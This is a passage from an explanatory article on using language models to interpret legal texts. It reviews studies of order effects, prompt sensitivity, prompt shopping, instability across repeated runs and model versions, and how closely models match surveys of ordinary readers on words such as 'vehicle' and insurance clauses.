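GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o often wrote a few noncommittal sentences instead of choosing a letter. They seemed less sensitive to the order of the options, but the spouses' names affected their answers, an irrelevant influence that few judges would think to look for. With Jennie filing for divorce and Mark paying, GPT-4 Turbo immediately committed to the second filing 18% of the time. Swapping the names raised that rate to 49%, and raised GPT-4o's from 24% to 47%.

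These results undermine Arbel and Hoffman's advice that judges check one company's model against another's, much as they might consult a second dictionary. If a judge gives GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet the *Famiglio* question with the first filing as option A, both choose the first filing with probabilities above 90%, and their agreement looks like confirmation. But if the judge lists the options in the other order, both models choose the second filing.

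Grimmelmann and colleagues suggest why models from different companies might share such a habit. Models are trained to predict text, and a simple pattern, such as people's tendency to pick the first option, may be easier to learn than a way of resolving an ambiguity. Meaning strongly predicts which option will come next when only one makes sense, but much less so when both are reasonable, and then incidental features such as position can decide the answer. If that is right, irrelevant cues will have the most influence in close cases, where a court is most likely to need help.

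Agreement between models is more convincing if it holds when the names, the phrasing and the order of the options change. But Grimmelmann and colleagues warn that controlling for the influences researchers have thought of doesn't prove that the models are relying on the right information.

### Shopping for a prompt

The changes in wording described so far were systematic or written by a machine. Waldon and colleagues instead made small edits to Judge Newsom's questions about "landscaping" and "physically restrained" to try to get the opposite judgment. They concluded that a model's judgments "can be easily 'gamified'" to suit what the user already believes. They used only two cases and tailored the edits to each, so their demonstrations don't show how often an innocent rewording would change a result, though a litigant has every reason to tailor the wording too.

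Purushothama and colleagues call this prompt shopping, which means varying the prompt until the desired answer appears. It makes even a low flip rate a concern. Suppose a share f of all possible wordings produces the answer a lawyer wants, and she tries n of them, chosen independently. Her chance of finding at least one that works is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

At a flip rate of 3%, the upper limit for one of Choi's steadier disputes, a user who tries 20 random rewordings has about a 46% chance of getting at least one flipped answer, and one who tries 100 has about a 95% chance. A judge who asks once in good faith would get the usual answer 97% of the time. So the same model can be fairly safe for an honest user but easy for a determined one to exploit. Deliberate edits should take fewer attempts than random ones.

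A judge can also shop for an answer without meaning to, by rewording a question when the answer seems wrong and stopping when it seems right. Each rewording may feel like a clarification. If she reports only the last one, readers of her opinion will not know that the model also gave answers supporting the other side.

Defenders of generative interpretation can fairly reply that lawyers and judges, too, pick whichever dictionary supports the reading they want. Arbel and Hoffman argue that the realistic alternative to a model is often "unreflective recourse to dictionaries", and that irrelevant factors also influence human judgment. They cite a finding that favourable parole rulings became rarer as a session went on and recovered after a meal break, along with a rebuttal that attributes much of this pattern to the order of the cases.

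The comparison with dictionaries has some force, but there are only so many dictionaries, and their editors wrote the entries before the dispute arose. If one side quotes a favourable definition, the other can check the same dictionary or quote others that disagree. A lawyer using a model, however, can write a new prompt for every case, and her failed attempts don't appear in the brief. Grimmelmann and colleagues add that readers can infer something about a dictionary's editorial choices, whereas a model is far more opaque.

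A court could reduce the problem by requiring the parties to disclose every prompt they tried, or by running a fixed set of prompts itself. Arbel and Hoffman expect such procedures and challenges from the other side to solve at least part of it. But someone still has to choose the fixed wording. In *Famiglio*, requiring the answer to take the form "The ___ filing" would have made GPT-3.5 favour the first filing, while requiring it to begin "The date of the" would have made it favour the second. Either rule would produce consistent answers but give no reason to believe them. A set of varied prompts is safer because it would at least reveal the conflict.

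### Whether newer models are steadier

Most of the models in these experiments are several generations old, and none of the 15 in the nine-wording experiment was a reasoning model. Purushothama and colleagues accept that their results may understate what models can do. Arbel and Hoffman make a similar complaint about Choi's test, which gave models shortened scenarios and did not let them reason.

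Arbel and Hoffman provide some evidence of improvement. In their 2026 experiment with 119 contracts and six leading models, they found only a modest bias toward the last option on the list, which did not affect their results. This bias was much weaker than GPT-3.5's bias toward option A. For a separate set of 145 contracts, they described each dispute and asked in one session whether the first party should win and in another whether the second should. The two answers were consistent about 85% of the time. In the other cases, they implied that both parties should win or that neither should.

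*Confidently Wrong* (July 2026) shows that a recent model can still be very sensitive to the format of a prompt. The paper tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 154 contract clauses, asking whether each contained a promise not to sue. The model got 83 right (54%) with a standard prompt that included worked examples, which are supposed to help. It got 143 right (93%) with only the rule, the clause and a request to answer yes or no. This is a single task, so it can't show how common such failures are. The clauses came with correct answers, which revealed that the first prompt was at fault, but a judge asking about "landscaping" has no such answers to check against.

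Reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore irrelevant wording. *Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026) tested 19 models, some of them reasoning models, on constitutional reasoning in about 196,000 evaluations. The models' labels were correct less than 70% of the time, and logically irrelevant features of the arguments influenced them heavily. Some medium-sized open models without reasoning did better than open models with it. Judging a constitutional argument is a different task from deciding what a word covers, but both require a model to ignore irrelevant features.

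The closest test of the original question on a newer model is *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), by Dawson Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider. They gave GPT-5 scenarios based on the same insurance material, with reasoning on and off, and used fewer wordings. According to a summary by Purushothama and colleagues, GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to changes in the prompt, but its answers still did not match those of human readers.

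Schneider and Anastasopoulos likewise report that even the leading models sometimes give an implausible answer to a yes-or-no question. If a judge rewords the question to check such an answer, a more stable model may repeat the same mistake every time, whereas a less stable one would have given conflicting answers and so a reason to doubt them.

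## Differences between repeated runs, model versions and companies' models

Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", then asked whether installing a trampoline counted, and got a yes. Grimmelmann and colleagues put the same two questions to GPT-3.5 and got the opposite answer, that installing a trampoline was "not typically considered landscaping".

The two conversations already differed in how they defined landscaping. ChatGPT's definition for Newsom covered changes to land "for aesthetic or practical purposes". In the later conversation, GPT-3.5's definition was designing, shaping or beautifying the area around a building, with no mention of practical purposes. A trampoline fits the first definition much better. Newsom had been unable to settle from dictionaries whether practical purposes count, and in each conversation a partly random choice of words largely decided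 that question.

Grimmelmann and colleagues consider the model's various definitions much alike and give more weight to the effect of wording that doesn't change the meaning. They traced the answers GPT-3.5 could have given to the first question and calculated how the odds of a yes on the trampoline varied with the wording of those answers. The odds were 71.4% higher if the list of examples ended with "or other elements" instead of "or other features", a difference that seems irrelevant to the trampoline. They were 29.8% lower if the definition contained the phrase "ordinary meaning", which merely repeats Newsom's question. Starting from even odds, these changes would put the chance of a yes at about 63% and 41%, respectively. Answers that contain a phrase may also differ in other ways, so these figures don't prove that the phrase alone moved the odds.

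This path dependence arises because a chatbot's first answer becomes part of the prompt for the next question. The overall chance of a yes is an average over every first answer, a, that the model might give:

P(yes) = Σₐ P(a) × P(yes | a)

A user sees only one definition, and the chatbot's verdict on the trampoline depends on that definition. If a judge regenerates only the verdict, the definition stays fixed and she will see less variation than there is. To see all of it, she has to start a new chat each time and ask for both the definition and the verdict.

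In *Deleon*, Newsom ran each query ten times. Grimmelmann and colleagues agree that repeating a query lets a court measure random variation, but only in the model it happens to be using.

### When a company replaces a model

Arbel and Hoffman asked an OpenAI model, davinci-003, which of the wife's two filings controlled in the *Famiglio* divorce case. It favoured the word "second" over "first" by more than 100 to 1. OpenAI had withdrawn the model by the time Grimmelmann and colleagues tried to check this result, so they gave the same prompt to the replacement OpenAI recommended, a version of GPT-3.5. It favoured "first" by more than 2 to 1. They compare the change to a publisher revising thousands of a dictionary's definitions at each reprint.

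Both figures are for answers of the form "The ___ filing". GPT-3.5 favoured the second filing when its answer began "The date of the", so the two versions may differ less in their overall reading than the odds suggest. A court that had relied on the figure of 100 to 1 still could not check it, because nobody can now run the model that produced it.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. *Confidently Wrong* describes a March 2026 test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 68 cases under an invented spacecraft certification statute, in which some exceptions had exceptions of their own. The model got seven cases wrong, and when the researchers reran each of those ten times, it never answered correctly. In April, its error rate under the same name had fallen from 10% to 1.5%, with no notice of a new version.

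The researchers' company, Aethis, is developing a rule engine to replace language models in this work, so they have an interest in finding models unreliable. Even so, the March result is a useful warning about repeated runs, because the model gave the same wrong answers each time it was asked. The change in April happened to be an improvement, but a lawyer who had quoted one of the March answers in a brief could no longer have reproduced it.

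Carissa Chen, an economics doctoral student at Harvard, found that models' answers to questions closer to ordinary meaning changed over time. She put 100 historical questions of textualist interpretation to 16 commercial models, in more than 800,000 queries. She found that a model might answer "Is a tomato a vegetable?" differently within a few months, whereas a person's answer would probably stay the same, according to *Can ChatGPT replace judges*, Harvard Law School's account of a panel at which she spoke. The account doesn't report how often this happened.

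### Twenty identical calls

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested repeated runs on a much larger set of disputes. They used 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented, which suggests the question was hard. They excluded very short and very long decisions, and lawsuits that depended on the law of a single state.

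OpenAI's o1 model then condensed each decision into five paragraphs, three on the facts and one on each side's strongest legal arguments. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme told o1 to present both sides with equal strength and not to hint at who had won. They also had it change the names, because the original decisions were almost certainly in the models' training data. Each question ended with an instruction to think step by step and say which party should prevail.

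The researchers sent every question to each of three models 20 times, with identical text and the temperature at 0. They called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers included at least one for each party.

| Model | Questions on which it was unstable | Answers that matched the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

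These models date from 2024, and they had to decide who should win a whole case. Purushothama and colleagues point out that this is a different task from saying what a particular term means. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often a model would change its answer about what "landscaping" means.

The definition of instability is strict, since one different answer in twenty calls makes a question unstable. If a model gives its less common answer 5% of the time, that answer will appear at least once in twenty calls with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The question will therefore probably count as unstable, even though 19 out of 20 users would get the same answer. Many of the unstable questions for GPT-4o and Gemini had only one or two differing answers.

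In other cases, the answers split almost evenly between runs. In one, Colorado had barred people from using records of traffic and alcohol charges to solicit business, and two lawyers and the director of a treatment programme challenged the law on free speech grounds. Out of 20 runs, GPT-4o gave its more common answer 12 times and Claude 11 times, while Gemini split ten to ten. The result depended on whether the restriction went further than necessary, and the models' answers to that question varied from run to run.

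A legal expert reviewed pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them, only differences in the weight given to each argument. Careful reading may therefore not reveal to a judge that an answer is unreliable, because an answer can be well reasoned even when the next run would reach the opposite conclusion.

### Why temperature 0 is not enough

Even at temperature 0, which removes the random choice of words, 20 identical prompts can produce different answers because the probabilities can shift slightly from run to run. Companies don't disclose how they run their models, so Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could only guess at the cause of these shifts. They suggested differences in hardware, the way a service divides work among its servers, and the order in which numbers are added, which can slightly change the total because computers round the numbers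 they work with.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes a later explanation from the company Thinking Machines. A service processes many users' requests in batches, which are larger or smaller depending on how busy the service is. Batch size affects the order of the calculations, so other people's requests can slightly change the probabilities behind the answer a judge receives.

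Usually this makes no difference. But when two words are almost tied, a tiny shift can change which one the model picks. The rest of the answer then follows from that word, as the trampoline verdict followed from the definition. Asking a model to think step by step makes its answers longer, so they contain more near-ties.

Engineers have since found ways to make runs repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes an option for this in SGLang, a program for running language models, with an average slowdown of 34%. A court that ran its own model this way could guarantee that the other side would get the same answer. On the Colorado question, though, that answer would be only one of two that were almost evenly split.

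Some newer models don't offer a temperature of 0. OpenAI fixed o1's temperature at 1, and Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested it separately on 50 of their questions. It was unstable on 14 of them (28%), a lower rate than GPT-4o's at temperature 0. With so few questions, though, o1's true rate could be from about 16% to 40%.

### Agreement between models

The three models were unstable mostly on different questions. All three were unstable on 24 of the 500 questions, about twice the 11 or 12 expected by chance, and the correlations between their stability scores were only 0.12 to 0.18. Yet their answers about which party should win agreed with one another far more than with the courts' decisions.

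GPT-4o matched the court in 53.9% of its answers and Claude 3.5 in 52.9%. If each had departed from the courts independently of the other, they would have agreed only when both happened to match the court or both happened to go against it:

0.539 × 0.529 + 0.461 × 0.471 ≈ 0.50

GPT-4o and Claude actually agreed 79% of the time. The same calculation gives about 50% agreement between Gemini 1.5 and each of the other two models, but Gemini 1.5 actually agreed with GPT-4o 72% of the time and with Claude 70% of the time.

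By these figures, consulting a second model also adds little. GPT-4o and Claude agreed in 79% of comparisons. Given how often each matched the court, they must have both matched it in about 43% of comparisons and both gone against it in about 36%. So when the two models agreed, they matched the court about 54% of the time, which is no better than GPT-4o did alone.

A model that disagrees with the court isn't necessarily wrong here, since at least one appeal judge sided with the losing party in every case. But something other than the courts' reasons led the models to favour the same party, and Blair-Stanek and Van Durme offer two explanations.

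One possible explanation for the models' agreement is that the summaries were slanted. Even if o1 followed its instructions carefully, five paragraphs may make one party's case look stronger than it did to the judges, who had full briefs and the whole record. If so, the models were responding sensibly to the same lopsided text. The other explanation is that companies train their models on similar legal texts with similar methods, so the models tend to give the same answers.

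The study can't separate the two. Lawyers could help by choosing winners from the summaries alone. If they leaned the same way as the models, the summaries would be the likelier cause. Whatever its cause, the models' leaning had little to do with who actually won, because they matched the courts only about half the time. The order of the parties in the prompt may also have contributed, since each model saw each question in only one order.

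Whether a shared leaning comes from slanted summaries or from training matters to a court that wants to use several models as a check. The court could correct slanted summaries by supplying the full briefs or by having each side write its own summary. It would have no such remedy for a leaning that all the models had acquired in training.

Chen suggests a more limited use for agreement between models. If many models give the same reading across different prompts and test conditions, as they do when asked whether a car is a vehicle, people may agree too. Varying the prompts is better than comparing two models' answers to one question. But the agreement rates on split appeals show that models can agree on cases that divided the judges, so someone would still have to check the models' shared readings against people's.

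### What has changed with newer models

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested models from 2025 and 2026 on 15 split appeal decisions, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. In one part of the study, they gave the models the facts and the legal issue but no arguments, and measured how often each model repeated its most common answer to a case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 95% to 97% of runs, GPT-5.1 in 89% to 93% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 89% to 92%. Each model's higher figure came from the setting that allowed more reasoning. Two small models repeated their most common answer in 71% and 72% of runs.

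It's not clear that this is an improvement on the models of 2024, because Blair-Stanek and Van Durme counted a case as unstable if even one of 20 runs disagreed with the others. If a model gave an unusual answer 7% of the time on every case, 20 runs would expose a conflict in about three quarters of the cases. If the unusual answers were concentrated in one or two cases, the rest would look stable. GPT-5.1's 93% would fit either pattern.

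Newer models also seem more consistent in some work outside the law. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models repeatedly check summaries for factual errors. The newer models' ratings varied less between runs, though the best of them fell just short of the usual standard for reliable ratings.

Suttle and Lillis then supplied arguments for both sides and swapped the order of the parties. Google had withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro by then, so they switched to Gemini 3.1 Pro and repeated the original prompts on it. Swapping the order changed the winner in 11% of trials for Gemini, 14% to 17% for GPT-5.1, 16% to 18% for Claude and 58% for one small model.

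They attribute these changes to the order of the parties because the rates mostly exceed the share of unusual answers in the earlier test. But that share understates how often two runs can differ by chance. A model that gives its usual answer 92% of the time can give different answers in up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or about 15%, of pairs of runs, even if nothing in the prompt changes. Gemini's 11% could therefore be ordinary variation between runs. For Claude at its higher reasoning setting, the same calculation allows only about 6%, so the order of the parties probably did contribute to its 18%.

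The change is much clearer in cases where the law points to a particular answer. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated an experiment that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann ran with 61 US federal judges. The judges had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed the damages of a passenger severely injured in a car accident. Kansas capped damages for harms such as pain and suffering at $250,000, while under Nebraska law she would receive the full $750,000. A Wyoming court had to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court had to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the one where both the passenger and the driver lived.

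Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the same briefs and legal sources as the judges and ran each of the experiment's eight versions 25 times at a temperature of 1. GPT-5 reached the expected result in all 200 runs, as did Google's Gemini 3 Pro, while the judges reached it 52% of the time. Older models varied widely, with GPT-4o at 90%, OpenAI's o4-mini at 79% and GPT-4.1 at 50%.

GPT-4.1's errors followed a pattern, although its score looks like guessing. It reached the expected result in every South Dakota case and in no Wyoming case. Posner and Saran suggest that it always applied the law of the parties' shared home state, whatever rule it was given. Repeating a single Wyoming case would have produced the same wrong answer every time. GPT-4.1 was released after GPT-4o, so a court can't assume that each new version will be better than the last.

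In an earlier experiment, Posner and Saran (*Judge AI*, 2026) had GPT-4o decide a war crimes appeal. The model followed precedent and disregarded how sympathetic the defendant was, and most of the other models they tried did much the same. The federal judges who had decided the same appeal were swayed by sympathy. Models from different companies can therefore decide cases similarly to each other but differently from experienced judges.

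Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota standard has only one correct answer, because it requires courts to weigh several connections, including where the injury occurred, and the cases leave room to depart from the law of the shared home state. GPT-5 gave the same answer in every run under the Wyoming rule, which shows that it can apply a clear instruction reliably. But if Posner and Saran are right about South Dakota, GPT-5 took the same side of an open question in all 100 runs under that standard, and Gemini 3 Pro took that side too.

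## How closely the models match ordinary readers

A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong about how people read a word. Researchers have compared models' answers with four standards: the answer most people give, the spread of people's answers, a court's ruling, and what the parties intended.

These standards can conflict. Suppose 60 out of 100 ordinary speakers think an insurance clause covers a loss and 40 think it doesn't. A model that always answers "covered" matches the majority but not the 60–40 split. A court might have ruled against coverage because of a precedent the speakers had never heard of. Or the parties might have agreed on a special meaning for a word in the clause, which a survey of ordinary speakers wouldn't show.

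Ordinary meaning concerns speakers in general, so the first two standards fit it best. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested during a Supreme Court argument that polling 100 ordinary speakers would probably be the most useful way to settle such questions. Engel and McAdams argue that judges need to know how the answers are distributed as well as which is most common, because the issue is often whether a term has more than one plausible meaning. If 51% of speakers would call a bicycle a vehicle and 49% wouldn't, "yes" is the better single answer, but it doesn't show a judge how closely speakers are divided.

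A model's ratings can move in the same direction as people's when the facts change, even if its "4" on a scale doesn't mean the same as a person's "4". *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) distinguishes between these two kinds of match. Policymakers would probably rely on the rating itself, so matching the direction of change would not be enough.

### A survey about vehicles

In 1958, the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. He wrote that the rule plainly forbids cars, but asked whether it also forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Legal scholars have argued over the example ever since, relying mostly on their own sense of what "vehicle" means.

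In a survey published in 2020, Kevin Tobia asked 2,835 Americans whether various objects were vehicles. He recruited them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Of the 25 objects, trucks ranked near the top, with 97% saying yes, and crutches ranked last, with 5.5%. Large majorities accepted cars, buses and ambulances and rejected zip lines and baby carriers. Respondents were divided on most of the others.

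Tobia found that law students and judges understood "vehicle" much as laypeople did. Corpus linguistics predicted the survey answers poorly because it tends to show a word's typical uses and miss its less typical ones. Advocates of corpus linguistics reply that the mismatch doesn't show which method is at fault. Engel and McAdams still consider the survey the best available evidence of what "vehicle" means, and used it to test GPT-3.5 Turbo.

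They chose this model over the more capable GPT-4 because they feared that a model built for accuracy would suppress minority answers. They asked each question 100 times at a temperature of 1, so that how often each answer appeared would reflect the probability the model assigned to it.

The first prompt repeated Tobia's question word for word. GPT always answered yes for 11 objects and always answered no for three. It separated the obvious cases from the debatable ones, but much less finely than people did, and it was far more likely to call a wheelchair, a toy car or a drone a vehicle. Asking it to define "vehicle" before classifying each object, a technique that often improves answers, didn't help. Telling it that 2,835 people had answered the question and asking what percentage had said yes didn't help either.

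The fourth prompt produced a much closer match. GPT again had to estimate how many of the participants had said yes, but using one of seven phrases, from "(almost) none" through "about half of them" to "(almost) all", instead of a percentage.

This success should be discounted somewhat because Engel and McAdams tested four prompts against the same survey and kept the one that fit best. They would need to test that prompt against a survey about another word to show that it works in general. They also used it to ask the model to predict what other people had said. Judge Newsom asked the model for its own verdict on the trampoline, which is the kind of question that failed.

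Engel and McAdams then used the fourth prompt to test how context affected GPT's answers. They told GPT that "vehicle" appeared in one of five rules, including a ban on vehicles in the park, and separately gave it one of six purposes that a rule might serve. Including the earlier prompts and a test of the word's meaning in the 1950s, they ran 17 tasks and 42,500 requests, more than a court or litigant could afford to put to people. But Tobia's respondents had judged the word without any rule or purpose, so his data can't be used to check whether GPT adjusted to context as people would.

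### Simulating the respondents

In *The Ordinary Meaning Bot*, Kruse (2025) tried to match the survey more closely by imitating the people who took it. He listed ten characteristics that might affect how someone understands "vehicle", such as age, education and owning a car, and estimated how common each was among Mechanical Turk workers. From these he generated 2,835 imaginary respondents and sorted them into groups of 25 similar people. GPT-4o then predicted each group's response to each object on the seven-phrase scale. Kruse repeated the predictions 50 times and averaged them.

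He compared the results with Tobia's using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two distributions:

D = maxₓ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

The test compared the cumulative distribution, across objects, of the percentage of people who said yes with the same distribution for the model's predictions. The difference was not significant, with a p-value of 0.915, compared with 0.28 for Engel and McAdams's best prompt, according to Kruse.

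A high p-value means only that the test failed to tell two distributions apart, not that they are the same, and with 25 objects the test can miss large differences. For two sets of 25 rates, a D of 0.16, or four objects, gives a p-value of 0.915. D would have to reach 0.40, or ten objects, to be significant at the usual 5% level. GPT-4o could therefore have been much further off without the difference being significant.

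The test result also doesn't depend on which object received which rate. If GPT-4o's predictions for trucks and crutches were swapped, the p-value would be the same. Kruse's chart is better evidence because it plots the human and simulated rates for each object, and the two rates are close for nearly every object.

However, the model may have been trained on Tobia's results, which had been public for years and which other scholars had discussed. Kruse accepts that he can't rule this out but argues that it can't fully explain the match. Tobia published averages, not individual responses, so a model that had memorised them should have done better when Engel and McAdams asked for the averages directly.

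That reply is weaker than it looks because Engel and McAdams used an older model, which may have memorized less. Kruse's prompts also still asked what share of a group would say yes, so a model that had memorized the published averages could have done well by repeating them with small adjustments. A much better test would be a new survey on a different word, conducted after the model's training ended.

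Kruse has turned his method into a public tool that locks the prompt and the settings. This would stop lawyers from rewording the prompt until they get a favourable answer, but any error in the method would also affect every case in the same way. A good result for "vehicle" doesn't show that the tool would be right about "landscaping".

### A harder comparison

Purushothama and colleagues used 138 insurance scenarios, which are closer to what courts decide. The human answers came from an earlier survey led by Brandon Waldon, in which about 1,340 native English speakers in the United States said whether claims were covered or answered "can't decide". Each scenario received about 30 responses.

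For each scenario, Purushothama and colleagues took the model's probability of "covered" and subtracted its probability of "not covered". The result, Δ, runs from −1 to 1. If the model's probabilities reflected human opinion perfectly, the share of people finding coverage would be

0.5 + 0.5Δ

They then fitted a straight line to the actual data and calculated R², the share of the variation in people's answers that the line explains. GPT-4 did best, with an R² of 0.60 on the plainest of the nine wordings. The post-trained Llama-70B reached 0.52. None of the other 13 models exceeded 0.27, even on its best wording.

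GPT-4's fitted line was only about half as steep as the ideal one, so its probabilities were more extreme than human opinion. The line implies that about 83% of people agreed when GPT-4 was certain of coverage, and that about 31% still thought there was coverage when it was certain there was none. Waldon's survey team had found that InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, also predicted more consensus than there was, although including worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem.

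Purushothama and colleagues also tested how well each model could predict the majority's answer. GPT-4 was right in 83% of the scenarios, or about 115 out of 138, while always answering "covered" would have been right in 61%. But to reach 83%, the researchers had to use the human answers to choose the value of Δ at which a prediction switched from "not covered" to "covered". For GPT-4 this value was −0.25, so some scenarios counted as "covered" even though the model leaned towards "not covered". A court with a new dispute has no survey answers to use in choosing this value.

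Some of GPT-4's errors may come from scenarios where respondents were almost evenly split. With about 30 responses to a scenario, a 16–14 majority could easily have gone the other way with different respondents. Martínez (2025) provides a rough check in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, where he put questions from decided cases about ordinary meaning to judges, lawyers, laypeople and language models. GPT-4 agreed with the lay majority on 78% of the questions, and on 83% of those where that majority was clear, so near-ties explain only some of the disagreement.

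One of GPT-4's errors concerned Belinda, a sculptor who fills her upstairs bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in. The tub cracks, and the paint seeps through the floor and damages her walls. Her policy covers damage from a sudden and unexpected "flow of water from an internal source", and gives burst pipes and faulty appliances as examples. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, with a Δ of 0.85, but only 17% of people thought she was covered.

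The obvious objection to her claim is that paint isn't water, but GPT-4 was instructed to consider "just how 'internal source' would be understood", and a bathtub inside the house fits that phrase well. Waldon's respondents answered a broader question, whether the policy as written covered the claim. GPT-4 may have made a mistake no ordinary reader would make, or it may have followed an instruction that the respondents never received. Researchers could find out by asking both the same question.

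The models may also look better than they are because they saw the survey answers in training. The survey data came out in 2023, and Purushothama and colleagues acknowledge that 14 of their 15 models may have trained on it. The exception is GPT-2, which was released in 2019.

Martínez and Purushothama and colleagues report similar figures but draw opposite conclusions. Martínez concludes that, under controlled conditions, models follow the lay consensus at least as often as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues reply that a judge should hesitate to trust a system that is wrong about a fifth of the time and can't reliably indicate when. Both can be right, and if courts misjudge ordinary readers as often as GPT-4 does, that is a reason to look for better evidence than either courts or models provide.

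### Which ordinary readers

The largest comparison using recent models concerns what is reasonable, not what words mean. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, 2026) put 25 questions to 26 models from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They asked, for example, how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat for repairs, and how many minutes a typical traffic stop should take. They also surveyed 500 people, about half of whom gave the figure they considered reasonable, while the rest gave the figure they considered ideal.

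The models' answers usually fell within the range of people's answers, but the two distributions were statistically distinguishable. The models' answers varied less than people's and tended to favour the government and companies more. They were also closest to the answers of respondents who were white, male, older and better educated. Patel and colleagues call these results suggestive and want more systematic research. They told the models to give a number without any reasoning, which may understate how well the newest systems can perform.

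Newsom had worried that training data underrepresents people who write little online, and this pattern fits that concern. The pattern matters for insurance and consumer contracts, where the ordinary reader is often the policyholder or customer. A model could match the average respondent closely and still misjudge how a clause reads to many of those customers.

### Court rulings as the standard

Scher (2025), in *Beyond Words*, compared GPT-4 Turbo with judges instead of laypeople. He chose eight cases that depended on whether a legal text was ambiguous, all decided between January 2023 and January 2025 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. For each case, he had Claude write 100 paraphrases of a question, which GPT-4 Turbo answered on a scale from 0 ("no") to 100 ("yes"). He averaged the five most likely numbers, weighted by probability, and treated the text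 as clear if the average was near 0 or 100.

GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with the majority of the judges in four of the eight cases. With so few cases, its true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%.

A model and a court could agree that a text was clear but disagree about what it meant. In *United States v. Paulson*, a statute made people personally liable for unpaid estate tax if they "receive" the dead person's property, "or ha[ve]" it "on the date of the decedent's death". The majority held that the date applied only to having the property, so people who received it years later were liable too. GPT-4 Turbo was almost as sure that the date applied to both verbs.

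The opposite happened in *Leuthauser v. United States*, where the court had to decide whether airport screeners were officers empowered "to execute searches, seize evidence, or make arrests". The court found it clear that they were, because they carry out searches. GPT-4 Turbo's answers clustered around 0, 50 and 100, depending on how the question was paraphrased, and averaged about 32. Scher suspects that the model read the list as requiring an officer to do all three.

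Scher's measure has a problem because he mostly asked whether a term applied to the facts, not whether it was ambiguous. In *United States v. Trumbull*, the majority thought "large capacity magazine" was ambiguous because "large" depends on context, and accepted the Sentencing Commission's definition of more than 15 rounds. GPT-4 Turbo answered with certainty that a pistol loaded with 17 rounds qualified. These views are compatible, since a magazine can be clearly large even if nobody can say where "large" begins.

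The court also had information that the model lacked. In *Toledo v. Kolc*, the judges decided that "charged with" in an extradition treaty did not require formal charges, after considering the rest of the treaty and similar agreements. Scher's prompt gave GPT-4 Turbo little more than the two words, so the model's uncertainty may have been a sensible response.

A ruling is poor evidence of how ordinary people read a phrase. In three of the eight cases, at least one judge disagreed with the majority about whether the text was ambiguous. Courts also defer to agencies and try to avoid loopholes, as the majority did in *Paulson*. A model that predicted all eight rulings would be useful to a lawyer, but its accuracy would not show how ordinary people understood the words.

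### Tests with a known answer

The models did best on tests of the fourth standard, the parties' intent. In experiments with hidden contract terms, Arbel and Hoffman could check each prediction against what the parties had written. The models recovered 88% of the terms, compared with 59% for practising lawyers. Laypeople were right about half the time, and law students did barely better.

Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals. The models were almost always right when the hidden term was commercially normal and right about 60% of the time when it was unusual.

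The models also used the text. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote contracts so that the remaining terms favoured the other side, the models' predictions moved in the same direction. On unusual terms, where relying on custom would give the wrong answer, the models still did better than every group of people.

This is strong evidence that models can recover a term the parties agreed on, but it may not carry over to ordinary meaning for several reasons. The most basic is that the two kinds of test differ in how they reward a preference for one answer. A test with one correct answer rewards a model for always choosing the most likely option. Suppose a contract leaves a 70% chance that the hidden term is version A and a 30% chance that it is version B. A model that always picks A will be right 70% of the time, while a model that picks A 70% of the time and B the rest will be right only 58% of the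 time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58).

If instead 70% of speakers read a word one way and 30% another, the model that always gives the first reading misstates the split by 30 percentage points, and the model whose answers vary gets it exactly right. Preference training tends to concentrate a model's probability on one answer. That helps when there is an answer key and hurts when the question is how far people disagree. Such disagreement often carries information about how subjective or ambiguous a question is, as Ni, Fan and colleagues point out in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*

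Reasoning models do well in logic and mathematics, where the premises determine the conclusion. But in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) found that the models they tested differed from people on inferences that a premise makes likely but does not guarantee. GPT-5 shows much the same pattern on insurance questions, where reasoning made its answers steadier but did not make them match those of human readers.

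The contracts in the experiment also differ from those that reach court. Arbel and Hoffman removed terms that the parties had negotiated, and the rest of each contract was written to fit those terms. For example, a price may be lower because of a missing warranty, or another clause may assume a deadline. If the parties never thought about a problem, the contract may contain no such clues. Arbel and Hoffman argue that many unwritten terms can probably be recovered too, at least where the parties didn't leave the point open because they disagreed. Their experiment can't test this, because a term that never existed can't be hidden and then revealed.

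The closest thing to a correct answer about a word's ordinary meaning is a survey of ordinary speakers. Two teams asked models to predict what other people had said about "vehicle", and the predictions came close to the survey results. Purushothama and colleagues instead asked models for a verdict on the insurance scenarios. Even with help from the human data, the best model missed the majority's answer about one time in six.

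## When models settle on one reading although several are open

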